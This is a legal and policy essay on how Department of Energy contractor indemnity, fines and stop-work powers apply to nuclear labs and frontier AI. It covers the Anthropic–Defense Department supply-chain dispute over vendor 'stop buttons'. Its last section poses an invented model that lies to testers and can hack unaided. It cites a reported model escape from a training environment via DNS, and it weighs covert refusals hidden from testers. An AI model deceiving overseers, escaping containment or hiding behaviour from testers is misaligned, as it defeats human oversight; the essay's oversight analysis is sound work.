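Since 1988 the Department of Energy has had to indemnify every contractor whose work for it risks a nuclear accident. The indemnity also protects anyone else who may be legally liable, according to the department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023). In 1957 the Senate considered the example of an airline whose badly maintained plane crashed into a reactor. The Price-Anderson Act would protect the airline, although it had never dealt with the government.

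DOE pays even if gross negligence, willful misconduct, sabotage, or terrorism caused the accident. It doesn't cover damage from acts of war, workers' compensation claims from employees who were doing the work that led to the accident, or damage to on-site equipment used in that work.

Courts in the United States can't award more than $16.592 billion in total for one accident, which limits what victims can receive as well as what the government pays. In November 2023 this ceiling rose from $13.703 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023), and the next adjustment for inflation is due in 2028. If a court finds that claims are likely to exceed the ceiling, the president must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days. Congress has promised to take whatever action it considers necessary, but that doesn't guarantee any particular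 sum.

In 2024, Congress raised the limit for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion. DOE can now grant the indemnity until 31 December 2065, according to the American Nuclear Society, a professional association.

DOE doesn't buy insurance for these risks, and it probably couldn't. American Nuclear Insurers, apparently the only seller of such cover in the country, routinely turns down DOE contractors because of the sites' history of contamination and lawsuits. In 1998 it estimated it could offer at most $200 million of cover, for premiums of up to $2 million a year.

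Even a small accident can cost more than a contractor earns. In May 2019 a subcontractor of the Los Alamos laboratory broke open a sealed capsule of radioactive cesium at the University of Washington. More than 200 researchers and other staff had to move out, and cleanup, rebuilding and other costs came to about $150 million. Triad's total fee for that contract year was $33.1 million.

### Other dangerous work

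Triad's contract includes the Price-Anderson indemnity as clause I-16. Clause I-28 adds a second indemnity under Public Law 85-804, which lets the president and certain agencies, including DOE, protect contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks in work that helps the national defense. DOE can choose whether to grant the second indemnity.

At Los Alamos the indemnity covers only claims by third parties, and only where Price-Anderson doesn't apply or its ceiling is too low. NNSA lists the covered activities in clause H-39. They include sending emergency teams abroad to deal with nuclear weapons, repairing American and British warheads and helping to secure nuclear material in other countries. The indemnity protects Triad, its three parent organizations, its main subcontractors and their employees.

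The indemnity's coverage of misconduct is less certain. DOE told Congress that the indemnity excludes liability caused by a contractor's gross negligence or willful misconduct, but the standard clause DOE cited doesn't mention gross negligence. If the contractor's senior managers acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct, the clause excludes the government's own claims against the contractor and damage to the contractor's property. On a literal reading of the clause, DOE would still have to pay an injured neighbor's claim.

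### Would either indemnity cover an AI accident?

Price-Anderson covers liability from a "nuclear incident" or a "precautionary evacuation," as the Department of Energy (2025) explains. The indemnity would apply if an AI system running a plutonium process made a mistake and contaminated a nearby town, because the cause of the release doesn't matter. It wouldn't apply if a model at the same laboratory escaped its controls and disabled a hospital's computers.

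A company that supplied the model would probably be covered for the plutonium accident too. If advice from OpenAI's model on Venado led to a release, OpenAI could be liable, much like the airline in the Senate's example, and DOE would pay.

Public Law 85-804 is more flexible, but H-39 doesn't list AI among the covered risks. Its broadest item covers critical national security work with nuclear, chemical, biological or explosive material, as well as nuclear weapons research. The president or one of three senior DOE officials must approve each project in writing. An AI model for designing warheads might qualify, but a general-purpose frontier model probably wouldn't.

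NNSA could add AI to the list. In the spring of 2020 it amended H-39 to cover Triad's work on COVID-19 from March to June of that year, including testing and the development of treatments and vaccines. An AI company asked to run a government project would presumably want a similar amendment before starting.

Without an indemnity, the contractor could ask DOE to reimburse the damages as an ordinary contract cost. DOE has acknowledged that, without Price-Anderson, it might have to repay at least some damages from a nuclear accident this way. But DOE can normally spend only what Congress has appropriated, a limit that doesn't apply to the Price-Anderson indemnity. A very expensive AI accident could therefore leave the contractor and the victims waiting for Congress to act.

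### The neighbors of Rocky Flats

The lawsuit over the Rocky Flats weapons plant shows how the nuclear indemnity works in practice. In 1990, the year after the FBI raided the plant, nearby landowners sued Rockwell and its predecessor, Dow Chemical. According to the Tenth Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court that heard the case, workers had mishandled radioactive waste for years, and some of it had reached nearby soil and water. Property values fell sharply when the news came out.

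The case took 15 years to reach trial. The neighbors won about $177 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and interest added another $549 million, according to Justia's *Cook v. Rockwell International* (2015). Interest made up more than half of the $926 million total, mostly because of the delay.

In 2010 the appeals court threw out the award because the trial had not established a nuclear incident as Price-Anderson defines it. The definition requires injury, illness, damage to property or loss of its use. The neighbors later conceded that they couldn't prove one. But in 2015 Judge Neil Gorsuch wrote for the same court that they could still recover under Colorado's nuisance law, as Courthouse News reported. Other courts have since treated this ruling as an outlier.

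The companies settled for $375 million in May 2016. Dow owed $131 million, and Rockwell Automation owed the rest because it had taken on Rockwell International's liabilities for the plant when Boeing bought that company in 1996. DOE authorized the settlement, and Rockwell Automation expected full repayment, according to its *Rocky Flats Case Settled* (2016). Dow had already said that neither its legal costs nor any judgment would affect it financially, because DOE had indemnified it.

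As both companies had expected, the Treasury paid the full $375 million in January 2017, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama Administration Paid $375M Settlement to Dow, Boeing in Its Final Week*. A DOE official said Price-Anderson required the payment. The reason isn't obvious, since the neighbors had given up on proving a nuclear incident. The companies may also have had a right to repayment under their old contracts, which Rockwell Automation cited alongside federal law.

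Rockwell had to pay the 1992 criminal fine of $18.5 million, but the settlement with the neighbors was 20 times as large. The settlement payment came almost 28 years after the raid, when few of the plant's managers were likely to still have the same jobs.

### Fines for breaking the nuclear safety rules

When Congress made the indemnity mandatory in 1988, it also let DOE fine indemnified contractors, subcontractors and suppliers for violating nuclear safety regulations. DOE's Office of Nuclear Safety Enforcement investigates most cases, while NNSA handles cases involving its own contractors. DOE must adjust the maximum fines for inflation, as it did in January 2023 (Department of Energy, *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties*, 2023).

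If a contractor breaks a directive that is only in its contract, DOE can't fine it and has to rely on contract remedies, such as cutting the fee.

Until 2005 the law exempted seven named operators from these fines, and DOE automatically forgave the fines of nonprofit educational institutions. Congress then replaced both with a cap, so DOE can't fine a nonprofit more than the total fees it received in the contract year of the violation. If Triad counts as a nonprofit, its cap for the first option year would be about $50 million, including its fee for work done for other customers.

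Under the cap, fines can take a year of a nonprofit's income but not its other funds. This is arguably reasonable, because a university may have little to gain from running a weapons laboratory and would be reluctant to risk its endowment. But the cap is the same whether a violation contaminates one room or a whole town.

None of these fines would apply to a dangerous AI model in an ordinary computing center, because running it would not violate a nuclear safety rule.

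### Lawsuits against contractors

The government is immune from many lawsuits, so people injured by a government project often have to sue its contractor. The contractor may have two defenses, which would matter most in an AI accident that no indemnity covers.

The older contractor defense comes from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court ruled that the company wasn't liable for carrying out work that Congress had validly authorized.

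The second comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), in which a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash because he couldn't open the escape hatch. The Court said that a manufacturer isn't liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government about any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

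The Supreme Court declined to extend this protection in two cases in 2026. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, a company that runs an immigration detention center wanted to appeal immediately after a trial judge rejected its *Yearsley* defense. On 25 February the Court unanimously refused because, as Justice Elena Kagan wrote, *Yearsley* "provides a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*, 2026). A contractor may therefore have to go through an entire trial before it can appeal. In *Court rejects ICE contractor’s right to immediate appeal*, Mann (2026) doubted that this would change much in practice.

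*Hencely v. Fluor* is more important for contractors who run dangerous sites. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was wounded in 2016 when a man working for Fluor carried out a suicide bombing at a base in Afghanistan. According to Bracewell (2026), a law firm, Hencely relied largely on the Army's investigation to allege that Fluor hadn't supervised the man as Army policy required, which let the man get bomb-making materials and move around the base alone. The lower courts rejected Hencely's claims because Fluor was supporting the military in wartime.

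The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three on 22 April 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*. The Court held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what it is being sued for. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* explains that Fluor's alleged conduct was contrary to its instructions. The ruling lets Hencely try to prove that Fluor was negligent, but doesn't decide whether it was.

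A contractor with doubts about a government training run has a reason under *Hencely* to ask for a written order to continue, since it could then argue that it had only done what the government directed. Under *Boyle*, it has a reason to disclose what it knows about the danger. It gains nothing under either decision by stopping. A contractor that warns the government and then obeys has a better defense than one that says nothing, but the work continues either way.

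A contractor might still have trouble using *Boyle* as a defense for an AI model. The government could approve the computers, the training data and a list of tests, but nobody writes precise specifications for everything a model learns to do, so a court might decide that the government never approved the behavior that caused the harm. If the contractor's defense succeeded and the government was also immune, the victims might get nothing.

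### What Triad could lose

NNSA publishes Triad's fees for the first six years, from which the table shows how much it failed to earn.

| Contract year | Estimated cost of the work | Award fee available | Fee not earned | Loss as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base year 1 | $1,796 million | $22.9 million | $7.7 million | 0.43% |
| Base year 2 | $2,002 million | $25.5 million | $3.1 million | 0.15% |
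| Base year 3 | $2,046 million | $26.1 million | $3.3 million | 0.16% |
| Base year 4 | $2,091 million | $26.7 million | $3.5 million | 0.17% |
| Base year 5 | $2,137 million | $27.2 million | $2.9 million | 0.14% |
| Option year 1 | $2,184 million | $27.8 million | $2.5 million | 0.11% |

In the first option year Triad could earn up to $49.7 million in fees, made up of a $21.8 million fixed fee and an award fee of up to $27.8 million. It earned $47.2 million, missing out on $2.5 million, or about what the laboratory spends in ten hours. If NNSA had withheld the whole award fee, Triad would have lost an amount equal to 1.3 percent of the cost of the work, or less than five days of the laboratory's spending.

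A single NNSA official decides the award fee, and Triad can't earn back in a later year any fee it misses in this one. If a halt pushes a milestone from September into October, Triad could permanently lose the fee for it, even though the work gets done.

The stop-work clause seems to let Triad ask for a larger fee after some halts, but clause B-2 makes this doubtful. Under that clause, the fee doesn't go up when the government changes the contract without Triad's consent. NNSA could argue that a stop-work order is such a change. Triad might then recover the costs of the halt but not the lost fee.

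A serious accident costs the contractor much more than a missed milestone. After the 2014 waste accident, Triad's predecessor lost about 90 percent of its fee for the year. Triad's largest annual loss was 19 percent, in its first year, when the cesium accident in Seattle happened. The fee table doesn't include reasons for the loss. But a contractor has milestones to meet every year, and a particular shortcut may never cause an accident.

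Suppose, as a made-up example, that shutting Los Alamos for one day would cost the government $6 million and make Triad miss a milestone worth $2 million in fee. Suppose also that continuing might cause an accident that would cost the government $1 billion and Triad a full year's fee of about $50 million. Considering only money, the government should want a halt if the chance of an accident is above 0.6 percent, while Triad should want one only if the chance is above 4 percent.

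The gap shrinks if Triad also expects to lose its contract. The four remaining option years were worth up to $210 million in fees, and with those at stake, Triad should want a halt at about 0.8 percent. The threat of replacement is therefore a much stronger incentive than the annual fee, provided the contractor believes it. The threat weakens as the contract nears its end, though the contractor may then hope to win the next one.

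The gap grows again for worse accidents, because the contractor can't lose more than its fees. If an accident would cost the government the full Price-Anderson ceiling, the government should want a halt once the chance of that accident reaches about 1 in 2,800, but the risk that Triad should accept wouldn't change. A government AI project with a small chance of a very large disaster would have the same problem.

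The example leaves out reputation, criminal charges and managers' desire not to hurt people. These may often matter more than the fee. They matter less when an accident seems unlikely or when someone else would be blamed.

### The argument over indemnity

DOE and its contractors argue that the laboratories couldn't operate without indemnity. Most of the companies and universities that answered DOE's request for comments in 2021 questioned whether they would keep doing nuclear work without it. One lawsuit could bankrupt a university or a small supplier, and the organizations most willing to take that risk might be those with the least to lose. DOE would then have worse contractors and probably more accidents.

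Indemnity also helps the victims, who don't have to work out which of several companies was at fault or whether it can afford to pay. If an accident causes substantial damage outside the site, the contractor can't defend itself by arguing that it was careful.

Critics reply that Price-Anderson protects the industry from the full cost of its accidents. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this mainly as an argument about commercial reactors, where critics see the act as a subsidy that distorts energy markets. The objection is weaker for the weapons laboratories, which don't sell electricity and would charge DOE for any insurance they had to buy. Critics have a stronger objection to the act's liability ceiling. They told DOE that the Fukushima disaster had cost hundreds of billions of dollars, many times what the act provides.

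The promise of quick payment also looks doubtful after Rocky Flats, where neighbors waited 26 years for a settlement. At the Hanford plutonium site, several thousand people sued over emissions that began in 1943. A jury heard six test cases and awarded two of the plaintiffs a total of about $545,000.

DOE goes further and argues that indemnity makes contractors safer, partly because DOE can fine only contractors that are indemnified. But Congress created that link and could allow fines without indemnity. DOE is more convincing when it says that its enforcement office, which is separate from the programs with deadlines, can resist schedule and budget pressure.

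Indemnity weakens a contractor's financial reason to stop work. The contractors in the Los Alamos and Savannah River cases were all indemnified, and some of them stopped work anyway. These cases don't show how much difference indemnity makes, because there is no similar group of contractors without it to compare them with.

The government could protect victims without protecting the contractor so completely. It could pay every valid claim and then recover several years' fees from a contractor whose managers had ignored a known danger. The contractor would then have more to lose by continuing work it knew was dangerous. Some contractors would refuse such terms or ask for higher fees. The threat of losing fees might also make managers less willing to write down what they know.

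Changing the contractor's incentives wouldn't fix the department's. An official who halts a project can see the effects in that year's budget and in the delayed work. But the Treasury paid for the damage at Rocky Flats decades after it happened, and the money presumably didn't come from the office that had wanted the plutonium.

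## Can an AI company keep a stop button of its own?

An AI company can keep only a weak stop button if the government holds the model's weights. It can decline a contract or refuse to supply the next version, but it can't switch off a copy on the government's computers. It may also lose the government's business if it tries to control what the model does. In September 2026 a federal appeals court let the Department of Defense exclude Anthropic after the company insisted on two limits on the use of its Claude models.

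### How the dispute began

DoD has used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. DoD hadn't treated these limits as a security risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

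In the fall of 2025 DoD asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to surveillance mostly on policy grounds, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate. His objection to autonomous weapons was largely about safety, because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for them given the harm a mistake could do.

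On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every DoD contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense. The threats were hard to reconcile, since invoking the Act would imply that national security depended on a company he was also threatening to label a danger to it.

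On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to provide what DoD wanted, writing that Anthropic could not do so "in good conscience." He accepted that DoD, "not private companies, makes military decisions," and had already offered to help it move to another supplier.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as DoD. Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Other agencies quickly complied. NNSA used its power to halt work to cut off a supplier, telling its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sending the company stop-work orders.

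Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March DoD's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. For up to six months, therefore, parts of DoD could keep running a model that the department had just called a national security risk.

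### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. On 17 March he told the California court that this was "reasonably likely."

Anthropic answered with evidence that the government never rebutted. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to DoD or a defense contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down that copy, and it can't see what users ask. Claude Gov includes software that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything. The two limits on use existed only as contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

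In a second statement, on 24 March, Michael wrote about new versions of the model and no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with one already in use. The government's lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not DoD's "true concern." They said DoD feared that Anthropic would secretly change a future model's behavior before delivering it, to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments.

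To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. DoD and the cloud companies test each new model before the department approves it, but they can't test every situation it might face. Anthropic therefore had no control over the model DoD was using, but it had a lot of influence over the next one, which DoD would want because AI is improving so quickly.

### How the D.C. Circuit read the law

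Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, it challenged his use of a 2010 law, section 3252. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could hear its challenge under a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how DoD gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that a model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk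 Label*.

On 25 September 2026, D.C. Circuit judges Katsas and Rao ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They held that courts owe the department more deference when a case involves national security. They also considered the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation.

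Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority disagreed, as CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The judges considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." They took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow." Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy.

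On this reading, a company can create a supply-chain risk openly. Training shapes how a model behaves, so a company that trains its model to refuse a task DoD wants done has denied the department that use, even if it announced the refusal in advance and had good reasons for it.

This also explains why Anthropic lost even though it had no kill switch. The law covers a system's design as well as its operation, and Anthropic would design every new version. As CCIA describes the majority's reading, shaping that design could make the company a risk whatever its motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as finding "ample support" for DoD's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a risk the law covered.

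The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It attributed the designation to the company's refusal to accept contract terms, not to its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing. In her dissent, she used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the law's legislative history, and reached the opposite conclusion. She thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." Anthropic had stated its limits openly and negotiated over them for months.

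Each side can find support in the definition's wording. "Manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general word in light of the more specific ones before it, which favors Henderson. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, so the majority's supporters can argue that it would have attached the word to the others if it had wanted to require malice throughout.

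Henderson also objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits DoD considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. That does seem to follow from the definition, whether or not the definition is right. Suppliers often restrict how customers use their software, and any such restriction could now be grounds for exclusion if DoD objected strongly enough.

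The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These requirements could protect a supplier if judges looked closely at the secretary's reasons, but the majority's deference makes that less likely.

### Why the California court disagreed

Judge Rita Lin decided most of the California case in Anthropic's favor on 27 August, about a month before the D.C. Circuit ruled. The two results differ partly because the statutes differ. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 law refers to "any person" and uses the more neutral word "manipulate." Lin concluded that the 2010 law was about covert acts and hacks, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by arguing openly over a contract.

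But Lin also found nothing to suggest that a company that had argued its case openly would go on to sabotage its own product. Many technology suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, so the danger was not specific to Anthropic. DoD's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department had used one by Michael, the official negotiating the contract. Nobody had recorded considering milder measures, such as not buying Claude.

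Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael had complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press," and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance." DoD replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin didn't believe this, because the limits had been in force for two years and the talk of a supply-chain risk started only after the dispute became public.

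The judge struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic after the government conceded that the ban had no basis in the statute. She didn't order DoD to use Claude, and she noted that the department could choose any supplier.

The two rulings can coexist. DoD told the D.C. Circuit in September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions," according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lin's decision stopped several civilian agencies from carrying out the president's order, but DoD could still exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law.

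On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed a preliminary order that Lin issued in March, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

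### Four powers a supplier might hold

Anthropic's dispute with the DoD was about limits in a contract, but a supplier might have four powers over its model. How strong these powers are depends mostly on whose computers the model runs on.

| Power | If the company runs the model | If the government holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a contract | Keeps the model from the government | Too late for the copy already delivered |
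| Limiting uses by contract | The company may be able to detect a breach and cut off access | The company depends on the government to obey |
| Training the model to refuse | Works, and the company can adjust it | Works until the government retrains or replaces the model |
| Withdrawing updates or service | Can stop the model at once | Stops only future versions |

**Refusing a contract** is the power with the widest support. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who backed the government in court, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that even this power has limits, though he didn't carry it out. Refusal also stops only one company's model. OpenAI announced a deal with DoD within hours of DoD's break with Anthropic.

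**Limits in a contract** work only if the customer respects them or the supplier discovers a breach. Anthropic couldn't see how DoD used Claude, so it might never have learned of one. If it had, it could only have complained or sued, and neither would have stopped the model immediately.

**Trained refusals** are part of the weights, so they still work on a classified network that the company can't reach. But they are imprecise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix this. A government that holds the weights may also be able to remove the refusals with further training, and it can test a new version and reject it if it finds refusals it dislikes.

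The worst stop button a company could build is a refusal hidden from testers. Secretly building one would probably count as sabotage under either reading of the 2018 law, including Henderson's, and would also confirm what DoD said it feared about Anthropic.

**Withdrawing service** is the closest thing to a stop button, but only while the company runs the model on its own servers or can cut off access. For a copy like OpenAI's on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, the company can only withhold the next version. The old model would fall behind its competitors, which might persuade a customer to negotiate over several months but wouldn't help in an emergency. The government also may not let the company leave immediately. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving DoD for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the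 transition.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth's January order covers every DoD contract for AI services, so in principle OpenAI, Google and xAI have to accept "any lawful use" in any new contract. In February he told Anthropic that DoD had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He was negotiating with Anthropic then, so his remark is weak evidence of what each company had signed.

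OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer." Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a staff message that The Information published. He was describing a rival's deal on the day his own company lost its place, so his judgment also warrants some caution.

Whether a safety layer gives a company any power depends on who operates it. If OpenAI ran the filters on its own servers, it could block a request or shut off the service. If DoD ran them on a classified network, they might give OpenAI no more power than Claude Gov's risk scores gave Anthropic, which couldn't see them. An OpenAI engineer with a clearance could notice a fault and report it, but could stop the model only if DoD had given her access to the controls.

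Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage open debate among the people who best understood how AI could go catastrophically wrong.

### Should the customer or the maker decide?

The government's case is strongest on accountability. Voters can remove a president who uses the military badly but not a company's chief executive. Thayer objects that DoD can't plan operations around an essential supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that DoD would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, an officer in combat might have had to wait for the company to respond. A supplier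 that could stop a weapon during an operation might also endanger the soldiers relying on that weapon.

Amodei defended Anthropic's limits to DoD by saying they came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing military operations. The maker has seen the model fail in training and in thousands of other uses, and some of those failures may not appear in the customer's tests. Thiokol's engineers had similar knowledge of the O-rings before Challenger's launch.

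Both arguments are good, but they apply to different decisions. A technician at Los Alamos can stop a dangerous job in a plutonium building but has no say in whether the country makes nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, an AI company has a strong claim to halt a model that doesn't work the way the customer thinks it does, and a weaker claim to forbid a lawful use that the model handles well.

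Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is mostly a safety measure, because the company argued that Claude would make mistakes. The surveillance limit is harder to classify. Amodei partly feared that Claude would collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which would be a fault in the model. But he also thought the law was out of date, and changing the law is a job for Congress. DoD treated both limits as an attempt to gain a veto.

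### Does the ruling reach a safety halt?

The D.C. Circuit case concerned limits on use, and the decision doesn't forbid a company to halt a model for safety reasons. But the majority's reasoning could cover such a halt, because the majority judged Anthropic by its actions regardless of its motives.

Suppose a company discovers after delivery that its model sometimes mistakes ambulances for military trucks in poor light. DoD disagrees about how serious the problem is and wants to keep using the model to identify targets. The company has several options, with different legal risks.

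An AI company could only send DoD a warning, which wouldn't count as manipulation even on the majority's reading. Yet DoD counted a mere question against Anthropic. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown when the company's leaders questioned the use of Claude in military operations. He later explained that this referred to a remark an unnamed executive had made to a software supplier. Amodei had assured DoD that Anthropic didn't object to the operation, and nobody showed that the company had tried to stop it. Another company might conclude that it is safer not to ask questions about how the military uses its model.

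The company could also refuse to deliver the next version until it had fixed the fault. This is less clearly manipulation, because the company would leave the existing model alone, but DoD might argue that the company was denying it a working system. The riskiest course would be to deliver a new version that would not identify targets in poor light. The company would then have designed the model to deny a use, which is close to the majority's wording, even if doing so saved lives.

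DoD doesn't have to designate a company that does any of this, and a secretary who agreed about the danger presumably wouldn't. The ruling matters when the company and the department disagree, but that is also when a company would need its own stop button.

A designation wouldn't undo the halt either, but it would punish the company by excluding it from DoD's business. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it, including the ban on contractors' dealings that Lin struck down, would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. A company facing even part of that loss has a strong reason to keep quiet about a danger that may never cause an accident.

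DoD could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to a safety pause, much as NNSA's contract lets any employee at Los Alamos stop imminently dangerous work. A company that halted its model under such a clause would have the department's permission. But Hegseth's officials might see the clause as incompatible with "any lawful use" and as another version of the veto he accused Anthropic of seeking.

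## Would the existing rules stop a dangerous AI training run?

At a national laboratory, the existing rules would let several people stop a dangerous training run but wouldn't require any of them to. A contracting officer could halt the run for 90 days without giving a reason. DOE's safety clause probably wouldn't apply unless the model threatened people's health or the environment before its release. If a company were training the same model in its own data center on land leased from DOE, the department might have no right to stop the run.

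### An invented case

Suppose DOE asks a laboratory's contractor to train a frontier model on government-owned chips. The run should take five months, and the Secretary of Energy has promised the president a finished model by the end of the year. In the third month, the contractor's testers find that the model lies about what it has done and that it can discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without human guidance. The cluster has no internet connection, and the model hasn't attacked anything.

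Models this good at hacking already exist. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the company's Astra model had reached a similar level, which OpenAI's safety policy labels "Critical."

The engineer supervising the run could end it in seconds, though she might not have the authority. At Los Alamos, clause F-2 would let her order a stop only if the danger were imminent. The laboratory's director could pause the run on much weaker grounds, but not permanently, because the contractor has agreed to deliver a model.

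The contracting officer has the clearest authority, because she can issue a general stop-work order without showing that the model is dangerous. But she doesn't have to act on the test results, and she works for the department that promised the model. If she hesitated, the secretary could tell DOE to issue the order, but he could also tell it to keep going.

DOE has another power that doesn't depend on the contract. Under its worker safety regulation, it can issue a compliance order that stops work immediately, as the construction lawyers Daniels and Hochberg explain. But the regulation deals with hazards to people at work, and a model that is good at hacking isn't obviously such a hazard.

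### Does "imminent danger" cover an AI model?

The safety clause lets the contracting officer stop work if the contractor causes "substantial harm or an imminent danger to the environment or health and safety." The model hasn't harmed anyone yet, so the officer would have to show imminent danger.

The contractor would reply that the model is sealed in a cluster and couldn't hurt anyone unless it escaped or someone stole or released it. Lying to testers doesn't endanger anyone's health. Some of the worst things the model might do, such as emptying bank accounts or stealing military secrets, wouldn't directly endanger health either.

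The contracting officer could answer that the cluster's isolation might fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI startup, had already shown that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain OpenAI's most capable models. If the model in the invented case could get into a hospital's network within hours of escaping, "imminent" might be a fair description. The argument would be much stronger if the testers had caught the model probing the cluster's defenses than if they had only a high test score.

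If the harm could come only after release, the clause almost certainly wouldn't justify stopping the training, because DOE could finish the model and then decide not to release it. But an unreleased model could still cause harm. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that someone could steal or misuse a model that its developer uses only internally. She also thinks a powerful enough model might escape or manipulate its overseers before its training is complete.

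Another part of the DEAR safety clause looks more useful. It requires DOE and the contractor to agree on operating conditions, which then bind the contractor. They could agree to stop the run if the model reached a certain score on a hacking test. If the contractor continued past that score and didn't correct the breach, the contracting officer could halt the run without proving imminent danger.

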